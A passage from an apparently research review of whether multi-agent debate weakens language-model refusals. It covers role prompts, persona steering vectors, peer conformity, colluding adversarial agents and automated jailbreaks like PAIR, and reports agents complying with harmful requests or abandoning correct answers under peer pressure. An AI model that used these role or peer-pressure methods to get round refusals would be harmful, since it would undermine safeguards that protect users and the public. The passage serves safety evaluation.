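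The rewritten requests were not fully matched between the single agent and the debates either. Qi and colleagues wrote a different version for each framework, but their results table has only one single-agent score for each model and dataset. Unless that score is an average over all the versions, the single agent can't have received the same text as all four debates.

How the program extracted the final answer also affected the scores. In Exchange of Thoughts, the last agent explained its reasoning and then put its answer on a separate line. In one published debate about a phishing email, all three agents went into detail, but the final answer was a single sentence naming the main stages, which a rater would find less harmful than the discussion. The program also cut ChatEval's final answers to 800 characters. These two frameworks had the least harmful final answers on average, which may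 be partly because the answers were short.

In Multi-Persona, if the judge didn't announce its decision in the expected format, the program could deliver a debater's response as the final answer. In one published example, the judge repeated much of the harmful content but said that acting on it was forbidden, and the program delivered the devil debater's more detailed response instead. Qi and colleagues don't say how often this happened. Their score for Multi-Persona therefore measures the judge and the program's fallback rule together.

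The margins of error in the paper appear to cover only the repeated scoring. The limited number of requests is a bigger source of uncertainty. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, which is plausible when some answers are refusals and others comply fully, the margin of error is about ±0.4 points for an average over 57 requests and ±0.2 for an average over 200. GPT-4's final answers to rewritten requests on Harmful Generation were between 0.14 and 0.30 points more harmful in debate than alone, so we can conclude little from those four comparisons.

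The datasets contain only requests that a model should refuse, so a system that refused everything would get a perfect score. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), a newer debate benchmark, addresses this by adding pairs of similar safe and unsafe prompts to harmful requests from four public collections.

### Newer models and commercial products

All four models that Qi and colleagues tested are now old. In their 2026 benchmark, Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra only on factual questions, with three of five agents colluding to argue for a wrong answer. Of the questions each system answered correctly without an attack, collusion led to a wrong final answer on 28.3% with GPT-4o, 6.9% with GPT-5 and 3.3% with GPT-6 Astra. Newer models seem harder for their peers to mislead about facts. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether they are also harder to talk out of a refusal, because they sent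 harmful requests only to GPT-4o.

Some developers now sell multi-agent modes of their own models, and two have published safety tests that compare such a mode with the single-agent version. Oracle's *xAI Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent*, a page for its cloud customers, describes agents that specialise in tasks such as searching the web or analysing data and then combine their work. According to Meta, Muse Spark's Contemplating mode runs several agents that reason in parallel. Neither mode is a debate in the sense used here, in which agents criticise each other's answers over several rounds.

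The results below are the percentages of harmful requests that each product answered or failed to refuse, so lower is safer. The Muse Spark figures are 100 minus the published refusal rate.

| Product and test | Single agent | Multi-agent mode |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20, plain harmful requests | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.20, jailbreaks in the user's message | 1% | 2% |
| Grok 4.20, jailbreaks in the system prompt | 0% | 0% |
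| Muse Spark, biological risks (BioTIER) | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Muse Spark, chemical agents | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Muse Spark, social engineering | 0.1% | 0.0% |

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) used an internal set of several thousand harmful requests in six languages, with another model deciding whether Grok had helped. The only difference between the two modes was on user jailbreaks, where the rate was 1% for the single agent and 2% for the multi-agent mode. Because the card rounds to the nearest percentage point, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1 to 5.

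When Grok had tools and could carry out harmful tasks such as fraud, the single agent complied with 30% of explicitly malicious requests, even without a jailbreak. xAI doesn't report this test for the multi-agent mode. It would have been the most informative comparison, because a real difference between the modes would have been much easier to see against a 30% baseline than among failure rates near zero.

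Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) shows the largest gap on biological risks, where the multi-agent Contemplating mode failed to refuse more than twice as often as plain Muse Spark. It did slightly better than plain Muse Spark on chemical agents and social engineering. Meta tested the Contemplating mode with the Meta AI app's safeguards in place. If plain Muse Spark was tested without them, the comparison may understate how much the multi-agent mode weakens refusals.

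The table omits cyber misuse because the report's figures for it contradict each other. The scorecard lists refusal rates on severe cyber misuse of 98.7% for the Contemplating mode and 99.6% for plain Muse Spark. The text gives the corresponding compliance rates, 1.3% and 0.4%, but attributes both to the Contemplating mode, the first for all cyber misuse prompts and the second for the most severe ones.

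Both sets of results come from the companies that sell the products. No independent group appears to have published the same comparison for a commercial multi-agent mode, but several have tested other systems built around commercial models.

*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) is the most relevant study because it compares GPT models alone with the same models inside five agent systems for scientific work. Some systems left compliance with plain harmful requests about the same or reduced it, but one, DrugAgent, raised it by 70 percentage points, to 72%. PAIR, an automated attack in which one model keeps revising a request until another complies, succeeded on 2% of requests against GPT-5.5 alone and on 38% to 60% when the model ran inside an agent system. So a recent model's refusals can still depend heavily on the software around it, although these systems add tools and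 scientific tasks rather than a debate.

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) tested computer-use agents on tasks where the user's instruction is innocent but carrying it out would cause harm. Multi-agent frameworks consistently had higher attack success rates than the same models working alone. They are also better at completing tasks in general, which makes the result harder to interpret because an agent that fails to finish a harmful task looks safe even if it never refused.

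Commercial systems can also mix strong and weak models, which Qi and colleagues did not test. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, with the stronger Opus 5 directing agents running on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Haiku alone accepted a forged claim on 22 of 180 facts, and the combined system did so on 20. The stronger model caught almost none of the weaker model's errors. The test measured false information rather than harmful content, but a system that leaves part of a harmful request to its weakest model could similarly fail to refuse it.

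## How assigned roles change what an agent refuses

Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why debates produced more harmful answers than single agents: the agents were playing roles, and they kept responding to one another. The effect of roles is easier to study, because researchers can write a role into a single model's system prompt and see what the model then refuses. Several groups have done this and found that some roles greatly weakened refusals, others strengthened them, and some made no difference.

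### What a role adds to the prompt

A debate role can have up to three parts: an identity, a task and a duty to disagree. The critic's role in *Judging with Many Minds* (2025), a study of debates in which agents grade other models' answers, has all three. The agent is a referee named Critic who must score two answers and find weaknesses, biases or gaps in the other referees' evaluations.

An agent's assigned character and its task could each compete with a refusal. Suppose a developer has trained a model never to give away the ending of a mystery novel, and a user asks who the murderer is. With a neutral system prompt, the model declines. If the system prompt says the model is the novel's editor, naming the murderer fits the character better than declining, since editors often discuss endings. If the task is to check whether the clues add up, the model can't finish it without discussing the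 ending.

The duty to disagree matters once another agent has spoken. If the first agent refuses to name the book's murderer, the most direct way for the second to disagree is to answer. The second agent could also object harmlessly, for example by calling the refusal too curt, but role prompts don't usually specify which kind of objection to make. An agent assigned to look for spoilers would probably refuse more readily, perhaps even when the user only wants to know how long the book is.

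Small differences in the wording of a role prompt could affect whether an agent refuses. In *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), the prompt tells debaters that they need not fully agree or disagree, because the objective is to find the correct answer. An agent can therefore accept a peer's refusal. The original prompt for Multi-Persona's negative debater requires disagreement, so that agent is not free to accept one.

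### Roles that weaken refusals

*Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) was an early demonstration of how much a persona can change a model's output. The study used the system prompt to make ChatGPT speak like each of 90 personas. Toxicity rose to as much as six times the default level and varied widely between personas. However, the study measured toxicity rather than how often ChatGPT refused, and the models behind ChatGPT have changed completely since.

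*PersonaHate* (2026), which aimed to generate hateful text for research on hate speech, measures refusals directly. It combined 100 personas with 34 identity groups to make 3,400 prompts per model, and compared these with direct requests. With personas, GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell from 96.2% to 29.5%. The other two models still refused most requests, though Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell from 100% to 79.9% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 100% to 87.7%.

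The researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I apologize" and "as an AI". A model that refuses while staying in character might not use any of these phrases, so part of the drop in refusals could be because the models worded them differently.

*Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) compares the effects of identity and task. The attack success rate was about 10% when the researchers asked harmful questions directly, and higher when they added a professional role. They also turned the questions into tasks that a person in that role might carry out. They then used a classifier to check whether the model's internal state looked more like its state before a refusal or before an answer. Adding a role moved the state modestly towards answering, while the role-based tasks moved it across the classifier's boundary between the two. The task may weaken refusals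 more than the identity does, although turning a question into a task also changes its wording and can disguise its purpose.

The effect of a persona may also fade. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models with personas at first followed more harmful requests than the same models without them, and refused more harmless ones. As the conversations went on, the models refused more harmful requests, and the gap between those with and without personas narrowed. If the effects of debate roles fade in the same way, the roles can't by themselves explain why harmfulness would rise from one round to the next. But the debates in the jailbreak tests lasted at most three rounds, which may be too short for a role to lose its effect.

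### What happens inside the model

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, investigated how a persona suppresses refusals in two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers, or vector. The researchers gave the models system prompts describing a compliant character and others describing the opposite, and subtracted the average state under the second set from the average under the first. The result is a vector v that represents the compliant persona. They could then push a model towards that persona without changing its prompt, by adding the vector to the state h at one layer:

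h → h + αv

where α sets the strength of the push.

On 313 forbidden requests, Llama's refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. Most of the lost refusals became incoherent or otherwise unusable responses rather than harmful answers. These made up 56% of its responses, while about 42% got past the refusal. Qwen's refusal rate fell less, from 69.0% to 31.9%.

Zhong and Li then tried to restore the refusals. Removing the persona component at layer 20 brought Llama's refusal rate back to 96.8%, but they had added it at that same layer, so removing it mostly undid their own change. The result at layer 22 is more informative because the persona had already passed through two layers. Removing it there brought the rate back to 85.9%, while removing a random component left it at 1.6%.

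They also tested a separate refusal vector. Adding it at layer 14, before the persona, barely helped, but adding it at layers 22 and 24 brought Llama's refusal rate back to 65.5%. They conclude that the model still computes that it should refuse, but the persona stops this from reaching the output. The layer-14 result is harder to interpret, since adding the refusal vector so early may have caused other problems.

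This is a plausible account of how a role could override safety training without removing it. However, a compliant character is different from a debate role such as critic or devil. Directly changing a model's internal state can also have a much stronger effect than any prompt, and the high share of incoherent output suggests that it did here.

### Roles that strengthen refusals or leave them unchanged

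*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested 12 personas on six open models. Eight were subject experts, such as a mathematician, and the others were a critic, a safety monitor, a helpful persona and a compliant one. The table shows the percentage of JailbreakBench prompts that five of the models refused.

| Model | No persona | Safety monitor | Average of all 12 personas |
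|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.7% | 69.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.0% | 29.1% | 17.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 68.4% | 68.4% | 65.2% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The safety monitor role made two of the models refuse more often, and a long description of the role worked better than a short one. The role made no difference to Mistral on this benchmark. The two R1 models had lost their safety training when they learned to reason from another model's outputs, so they had no refusals for the role to strengthen.

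The averages include the safety monitor, which hides some of the other personas' effect. Without it, the other 11 personas averaged about 52% for Qwen, roughly four percentage points below the rate with no persona. This is weak evidence of harm because the percentages are consistent with a test of only 79 prompts, where four points is about three prompts. An average could also hide a critic or compliant persona that weakened refusals much more than the subject experts did.

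Hu and colleagues found that personas had larger effects, good and bad, on models with more training in following system prompts. Commercial models usually have a lot of this training, so they may respond strongly to both protective and adversarial roles.

In *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment*, Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2026) deliberately assigned protective roles. They told a model to answer as a mother and a school principal, with almost no further description. In a second version, critics with these roles read each answer and either accepted it or sent it back with comments, for up to two rounds. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts.

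| Model | No role | Protective roles | Protective roles and critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.4% | 59.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma3-12B | 78.4% | 59.0% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.2% | 35.4% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.9% | 20.0% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 34.8% | 16.0% | 3.0% |

Assigning roles alone made every model safer, and adding critics made them safer still. The size of the improvement depends partly on how Zhou and colleagues chose the roles. They tried many candidates on a safety benchmark and kept the best combination. The main results also measure only safety, so they don't show how often agents in the mother and principal roles would refuse harmless requests.

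Both the criticism and the critics' roles seem to have mattered. When Qwen3-8B worked from a written list of safety principles instead of roles, 34.8% of its responses were unsafe, almost the same as with protective roles. Adding critics who used the principles reduced this only to 30.4%, compared with 12.6% for critics who had the roles.

Qi and colleagues also tested a version of DeepSeek-V3, and its final answers to plain requests were more harmful in debates than when it answered alone. In Zhou and colleagues' system, by contrast, critics almost eliminated the model's unsafe responses. The two experiments differ in many ways, including the role of the other agents. Zhou and colleagues' critics judged whether an answer was acceptable, while the critics in AgentVerse tried to improve it. Qi and colleagues suggest writing stronger safety constraints into debate personas as a defence, though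 they didn't test this.

Personas can also make a model refuse things it should answer. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open models how people of various genders, races, religions and disabilities would classify ordinary text. On a task about offensive language, adding a persona raised the refusal rate by about 14 percentage points for Llama3-8B and 13 for Gemma2-9B. Six models never refused, with or without a persona.

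Across all the tests, the choice of model had the largest effect on refusals, followed by the task, the persona and the exact wording of the prompt. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier research overestimated the effect of personas. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) also found that refusals depend on the persona, the prompt template and the social group in question. But a demographic persona is not told to disagree, so its effect may be a poor guide to how the role of devil or critic in a debate changes refusals.

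Developers may be able to make refusals depend less on assigned roles. *Making Your LLMs More Objective* (2026) proposes safety training that aims to keep a model's decisions the same whatever traits its prompt assigns.

In a group, one agent's role can also affect the others. *Evil Geniuses* (Tian et al., 2023) found that harmful roles could spread through a system of agents. *PsySafe* (Zhang et al., 2024) found the same kind of spread when agents were given harmful personality traits.

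### Separating roles from debate

Qi and colleagues gave roles only to the debating agents, not to the single agent. Separating the effect of the roles from that of the debate would take four conditions:

| | No role | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | A neutral agent answers by itself | An agent with a debate role answers by itself |
| In debate | Neutral agents debate | Agents with roles debate |

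Their experiment tested a single model without roles and a debate with roles. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues tested a single model and a debate, both without roles, but it used only GPT-4o, and harmful answers were too rare in both conditions to show whether debate alone made a difference. No published study appears to have tested the roles from the four frameworks outside a debate.

The next table uses five hypothetical results to show why the missing conditions matter. Each result is the number of harmful final answers to 100 requests.

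| What is happening | No role, alone | Role, alone | No role, debate | Role, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only roles weaken refusals | 2 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Only debate weakens refusals | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Each contributes half | 2 | 11 | 11 | 20 |
| Roles do harm only in a debate | 2 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Debate partly corrects the roles | 2 | 40 | 2 | 20 |

Researchers who tested only the first and last conditions would get 2 and 20 in every case and conclude that debate is ten times worse. In the first case, a designer could fix the problem by rewriting the roles and keeping the debate. In the second, new roles would not help. In the last, debate makes the system safer, and removing it while keeping the roles would double the number of harmful answers.

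Researchers can check whether roles and debate depend on each other by calculating:

(role in debate − no role in debate) − (role alone − no role alone)

This is zero in the first three cases, 18 in the fourth and −20 in the fifth.

*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) measured Gemini 3 Flash's detection rate with neutral and security-minded versions of both the system prompt and the user prompt. With a neutral system prompt, the security-minded user prompt raised detection from 52.8% to 67.4%. With a security-minded system prompt, it lowered detection from 98.5% to 85.7%. The user prompt's average effect was only 0.9 points because these two large, opposite effects nearly cancel.

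The closest existing experiment with debates is in *RADAR* (2025), where agents judged whether content was safe rather than deciding whether to answer a harmful request. Debate with specialised roles worked best, followed by debate without roles and then independent votes. However, these three versions don't cover all four combinations of roles and debate.

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) studies role-play in single models, but its design would suit the missing experiment. It pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same format, which helps distinguish a specific effect on safety from a general change in how the model responds. It keeps only the harmful requests that the model refuses without role-play, since those are the only refusals that role-play could reverse. It also counts harmful answers separately from other non-refusals, such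 as evasive or irrelevant responses.

### What the first round can show

Qi and colleagues base the role explanation mainly on the first round, when most debates already scored higher than the single agent. If the agents hadn't yet read each other's responses, their roles would be the most likely reason for the higher scores. But in Multi-Persona and ChatEval, the agents speak in turn, so only the first speaker answers before reading another agent's response.

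The scores also don't support the paper's statement that "the majority of agents" were more harmful in the first round. They record only the worst response in each round, so one agent can raise the score while the others refuse. Taking the worst of several responses can raise the score even if the roles have no effect.

Extra responses probably don't account for the whole gap, though. On its own, GPT-4o averaged 1.00, the lowest possible score, on the Harmful Generation dataset. It had no failures in about 57 requests, so its true failure rate is probably no higher than about 5%. At that rate, the worst of nine independent responses would average at most about 2.5. The worst responses in GPT-4o's Multi-Persona debates averaged 3.12, so the roles, the interaction or both must have made its responses more harmful. Extra responses alone could explain the lower averages for ChatEval (2.00) and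 Exchange of Thoughts (1.34).

Researchers with the full transcripts could get better evidence without running new debates. The angel, the general public, Kitty and Peter write their opening answers in an assigned role but without having read another agent's response. Comparing each of these answers with one from the neutral agent would show the effect of the roles alone.

The devil and the critic need a separate test because their instructions to disagree have no effect unless they have another agent's response to disagree with. Researchers could show the same prewritten refusal to each of them and to a neutral agent. If the devil answered the harmful request more often than the neutral agent did, its role would be the cause. If both answered equally often, but more often than an agent that had seen no refusal, the cause would be reading another agent's response.

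## How agents influence one another over repeated rounds

Reading its peers' answers can lead an agent to change its own. An agent may refuse a harmful request and then read a peer's detailed answer to it, or comply and then read a peer's refusal.

### What happens in a new round

In each new round, the program that runs the debate adds the peers' latest answers, and usually the agent's own earlier answer, to each agent's prompt and asks for an updated response. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, the influence of identical text changed substantially depending on whether it was labeled as the reading agent's own or as another agent's.

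An agent that reads a peer's answer may correct a mistake in it, copy its conclusion, or elaborate on it. Elaboration makes little difference on a mathematics question, where researchers score only the final number, but it can matter a lot on a harmful request. If one agent gives a vague answer rated 3 for harmfulness and the next agent fills in the missing detail, the rating could rise to 5 even though neither agent has switched from refusing to helping.

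Agents often settle on a new answer before they write any reasoning. *Who Convinced Whom?* tested this by stopping agents as soon as they had read their peers' answers and forcing them to choose an option. When Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer during a debate, the forced choice matched the answer it then wrote in 65.4% of cases, compared with 22.3% when it changed its answer after reconsidering alone. The gap was smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, at 52.4% against 35.4%. So if an agent drops a refusal and then explains why, the explanation may have little to do with the change. The test questions included harmful requests, but these figures combine them with questions about facts and morals. The agents also chose from fixed options instead of writing free answers.

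### Persuasion, conformity and drift

An agent may change its answer through persuasion, when a peer gives a convincing reason, or through conformity, when its peers disagree with it, whatever their reasons. It may also change its answer just because it was prompted again.

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated these causes. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 multiple-choice exam questions. When they disagreed on a question, each agent answered it again separately under three conditions: without seeing its peers' answers, seeing only which options they had chosen, and seeing both their choices and their reasoning. This gave 5,200 cases, one for each agent on each disputed question.

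In 37% of the cases, the agent changed its answer without seeing anything from its peers. In the remaining 3,277 cases, the agent switched to a peer's answer 960 times when it saw only the peers' choices, and another 487 times only when it also saw their reasoning. Conformity therefore looks about twice as common as persuasion. But a case counted as conformity whenever the choices alone were enough, even if the reasoning would also have convinced the agent.

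Neither kind of influence consistently improved or worsened the agents' answers. Conformity led agents to correct 349 wrong answers and abandon 295 correct ones, while reasoning led them to correct 146 and abandon 166. The majority vote was right on 77.35% of all questions whether the agents had read each other's reasoning or reconsidered alone.

Drift is a gradual change in the question the agents are trying to answer. Suppose again that a model should never give away the ending of a mystery novel, and one agent names the murderer anyway. A second agent objects that the motive makes no sense, and a third suggests a better one. The agents are now discussing the motive, and none is considering whether to reveal the ending. The growing transcript may make drift worse. If three agents each write 400 words about a 30-word request, the request is about 2% of what the next agent reads.

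Many systems repeat the original request in every round, which should limit drift. None of the studies described here measured drift separately from persuasion and conformity, so its importance for harmful requests is unknown.

### An early test with harmful requests

*Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate* (Chern, Fan and Liu, 2024) appears to be the earliest direct comparison of debate and a single model on harmful requests. Chern, Fan and Liu tested pairs of agents running on models that are now obsolete. They used three versions of Meta's Llama-2-7b: the base model, the safety-trained chat model, and an "uncensored" chat model whose further training had weakened its refusals. They also used OpenAI's text-davinci-003, text-curie-001 and GPT-3.5-turbo.

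The 100 test prompts came from a collection of about 39,000 attacks that people had tried on Anthropic's language models. They included requests for advice on taking revenge and committing card fraud. According to the paper, the prompts came from the 5% of conversations with the highest harmlessness scores. Taken literally, this would select attacks that had been relatively unsuccessful, but the paper's conclusion describes them as previously successful.

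Chern and colleagues set each agent to be harmless, neutral or harmful. Harmless agents had instructions to give safe answers, neutral agents received only the request, and harmful agents had prompts that made a harmful answer more likely. Each agent answered alone and then revised its answer twice after reading its partner's. In a control condition called self-reflection, single agents revised their own answers twice without a partner.

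The table gives average scores from the researchers' own toxicity classifier, where 0 is the least toxic and 1 is the most. "Llama chat" is the safety-trained model, and "Llama uncensored" is the one with weakened refusals.

| Agent | Partner | First answer | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama uncensored, harmful | None (self-reflection) | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Llama uncensored, harmful | Same model, harmful | 0.62 | 0.52–0.53 |
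| Llama uncensored, harmful | Llama chat, harmless | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Llama chat, harmless | Llama uncensored, harmful | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Davinci, neutral | Davinci, harmful | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Davinci, harmful | Davinci, neutral | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Curie, harmful | GPT-3.5-turbo, harmless | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, harmless | Curie, harmful | 0.20 | 0.17 |

The harmful Llama agent became less toxic when paired with a harmless one, but about half of the improvement also occurred when it reflected alone. Pairing two harmful Llama agents worked no better than having one reflect alone, so the extra benefit came from having a safe partner. The base Llama model did not get this extra benefit, since its score fell about as much with a harmless partner (from 0.57 to 0.43) as when it reflected alone (from 0.55 to 0.41).

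The harmless Llama agent became somewhat more toxic when paired with the harmful one, but the harmful agent improved by a larger amount. Chern and colleagues don't report the harmless agent's toxicity after reflecting alone, so the increase may not be entirely due to its partner. In another test, they kept one agent's answer fixed for five rounds and let only the other agent revise. The harmful agent changed more in response to a fixed harmless answer than the harmless agent did in response to a fixed harmful one. Most of the change happened in the first two rounds.

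With davinci, the harmful agent had the stronger influence. The neutral agent's toxicity score more than tripled, and the harmful agent's score also rose, whereas it would have fallen if the two had only moved towards each other's answers. The agents may have been elaborating on each other's answers, although the averages can't show this.

The davinci results are less reliable than the Llama results. Before any discussion, harmless davinci agents scored 0.41 in the single-agent test but only 0.21 and 0.22 in the debate test. These first answers should have been about equally toxic, so some other difference between the tests must have affected them. The corresponding Llama scores differed by no more than 0.02. The neutral and harmful davinci agents also have no self-reflection control.

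The classifier is another weakness. Its F1 score was about 0.75 out of 1, a measure that combines the share of flagged messages that are offensive with the share of offensive messages it flags. It also rates offensiveness rather than harm, so polite instructions for a crime could score low, and a safe answer that quotes a toxic one could score high.

A lower score doesn't always mean that an agent has refused. In one published exchange, a davinci agent first listed crimes and resources for committing them. After reading a peer's refusal, it gave a less harmful answer that still offered help, but with warnings and no specifics.

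Chern and colleagues also scored the responses with Perspective API, a public toxicity classifier. By this measure too, the harmful Llama agent improved more beside a harmless partner than alone. The harmless partner's score barely changed, going from 0.078 to 0.081. Perspective API had an F1 score of only 0.475 on the researchers' test data, so its scores can't establish whether the harmless agent really got worse.

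These results show that the same procedure can raise or lower toxicity depending on which agents take part. They don't contradict the results of Qi and colleagues, whose debates ran entirely on one model and gave agents roles rather than safe or harmful intentions.

### Influence on ordinary questions

Most research on influence between agents measures wrong answers, which are easier to identify than harmful ones. Wynn and colleagues found that agents changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. An agent was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no peer agreed. Some agents kept their correct answers after the first exchange but gave them up after the second.

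Accuracy fell most when agents debated with weak partners. On a general knowledge test, a group of one Llama-3.1-8B agent and two weaker Mistral-7B agents scored 40% by majority vote before debating and 28% afterwards. But on the same test, a group of one GPT-4o-mini agent and two Llama agents improved from 65% to 68%. Wynn and colleagues also told agents to maximise a payoff that depended only on being correct. The agents were no more likely to keep correct answers, and in many cases they abandoned more of them.

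Hao and colleagues found a less harmful pattern, with corrections at least as common as new errors in every combination of model and test. Each debate used copies of a single model, so no group included an obviously weaker member. An agent's accuracy also depended strongly on its peers' answers. When the researchers gave an agent answers from four peers and controlled how many were correct, its accuracy was 5.6% with none correct, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

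Language models are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with opinions in the prompt at the expense of the truth. Researchers first studied this in conversations with users. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) cites later work in which sycophancy between agents led groups to agree too early and made them less accurate than a single agent. It adds that earlier studies didn't separate the effect of what peers wrote from the effect of the prompt's structure, a problem that also applies to harmful requests.

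A single persuasive agent can lastingly reduce a group's accuracy. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) put one adversary in a group of three agents and told it to argue for a wrong answer. This generally reduced the accuracy of the majority vote by 10 to almost 40 percentage points. Even when the researchers extended the debate to as many as nine rounds, the other agents kept the wrong answer once they had accepted it.

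The adversary's influence depended heavily on the underlying model. Over three rounds, agreement with the adversary rose by 28 to 40 percentage points in GPT-3.5 groups, depending on the test, but fell by 5 to 10 points in GPT-4o groups. Warning the agents about a possible adversary helped most models, but not all.

An attack can also succeed without persuading anyone. In tests by Liu and colleagues, three colluding agents out of five often led GPT-4o systems to a wrong final answer, but only 3.26% of the honest agents that began with the correct answer switched during the debate. The colluding agents probably succeeded mainly because they supplied most of the responses that the orchestrator read. A harmful final answer likewise doesn't prove that any agent stopped refusing.

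### The pattern of connections

Influence also depends on which agents read each other's answers. In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested groups of six GPT-4o-mini agents, one of which spread false information over ten rounds. On simple factual statements, the honest agents' accuracy fell from 93% to 84% when the agents formed a chain, and from 95% to 67% in a more densely connected star-shaped network.

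Yu and colleagues' results do not consistently support their conclusion that highly connected systems are more vulnerable. When every agent read every other agent, accuracy on the factual statements fell from 94% to 80%, half the drop in the star network. On mathematics problems, the fully connected group ended with the highest accuracy. More connections let the attacker reach more agents but also let honest agents read more honest answers.

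Harmful content spread much less than false information. Yu and colleagues tested a fully connected group of five attackers and one normal agent, all running on GPT-3.5-turbo. They gave the group harmful requests and scored the responses with OpenAI's moderation tool. The attackers' average toxicity was 0.920, while the normal agent's was 0.097.

This is the best evidence here that a refusal can withstand a harmful majority. However, the attackers' prompts gave them malicious personality traits, and the researchers attribute the result to safety training that makes a model sensitive to crude harmful content. A peer in an ordinary debate would more likely present harmful information politely, as a helpful answer. The toxicity score also doesn't show whether the normal agent refused or gave some help in inoffensive language.

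### Whether a refusal persuades as well as an answer

These findings are hard to apply to jailbreaks because refusals differ from factual answers. An agent that gets an exam question wrong may not know the answer, so its peers' answers give it useful information. A safety-trained model has learned to refuse certain requests whether or not it knows the answer. Asad and colleagues found that models refused some requests nearly every time and answered others nearly every time. Peers probably have more influence on how an agent responds to requests between these extremes.

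Many refusals are also short and use stock phrases, while a compliant answer may contain several paragraphs about the request. In experiments where agents chose from fixed answer options, *Who Convinced Whom?* and Hao and colleagues both found that an agent's reasoning can influence its peers more than its conclusion alone.

Hao and colleagues tested this with a single peer that gave a wrong answer in one of four ways. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer. These percentages are higher than they would be in an ordinary debate because the researchers chose 500 cases in which agents seemed likely to give way.

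| What the peer gave | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A statement that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text that didn't solve the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Plausible but wrong reasoning about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Every model was most likely to adopt the wrong answer when given reasoning about the specific question. Compared with a bare statement, generic text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer but DeepSeek less likely. The reasoning was also longer, so its content may not explain the whole difference.

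If harmful requests follow the same pattern, a detailed answer would sway a refusing agent more than a stock refusal would sway a compliant one. A refusal that explained the specific harm might be more persuasive. Researchers could test this by giving agents the same harmful answer alongside either a short refusal or a reasoned one of matching length, but none of these studies did so.

Once an agent has written harmful instructions, they remain in its peers' context even if another agent then refuses. The refusal gives a compliant agent a reason to stop, but a later agent can still copy or improve the instructions with less work than writing them from scratch.

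*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) measured how another agent affects refusals, though without a debate. One agent asked another questions from Do Not Answer, a dataset that Qi and colleagues also used. Agents complied more often when they had lower status than the agent asking. This suggests that giving one agent authority over another in a debate could make the lower-status agent less likely to refuse. For ordinary peer influence, however, *Who Convinced Whom?* found that a stated record of correct answers mattered more than professional status.

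### Debates that stop early

When some debates stop early, average harmfulness can change between rounds because the average covers a different set of debates. This survivorship bias can make a debate system look more harmful over time even when the discussion is making its answers safer.

Suppose researchers run 100 debates. In 60 of them, all the agents refuse, the harmfulness score is 1, and the debate ends after the first round. The other 40 average 3.5 in the first round and 3.0 in the second. The reported average is 2.0 for the first round, across all 100 debates, and 3.0 for the second, across only the 40 that continued. The reported average rises by 1 point even though the debates that continued became less harmful.

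The change in the reported average has two parts:

(3.0 − 3.5) + (3.5 − 2.0) = −0.5 + 1.5 = 1.0

The first part is the real change in the 40 debates that continued, and the second is the effect of leaving out the 60 that stopped. A plot of the averages shows only the sum of the two.

The bias can also lower the reported score. If agents quickly agree on harmful answers and those debates end, the remaining debates may be safer than average. The direction of the bias depends on whether refusals or harmful answers satisfy the stopping rule sooner.

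Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing the same 40 debates in both rounds, which gives a fall of 0.5 points. Or they can carry forward the last score of each debate that stopped and average over all 100, which gives 2.0 and then 1.8. The second method is closer to what users would experience, because the system stops after those refusals.

Another option is to run every debate for the same number of rounds, as Chern and colleagues did. Their scores therefore don't have this bias, unlike the round-by-round scores of Qi and colleagues. But a fixed number of rounds can force agents to keep discussing a request that the real system would already have refused, so this method measures the effect of repeated discussion rather than how often the real system would fail.

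### What decides the direction

Whether debate makes harmful answers more likely depends on how many agents are willing to comply at the start and on which kind of answer convinces the others. To see how much the second factor matters, suppose three agents first decide independently whether to comply with a request, and then all settle on the same decision. The table gives the chance that the group complies.

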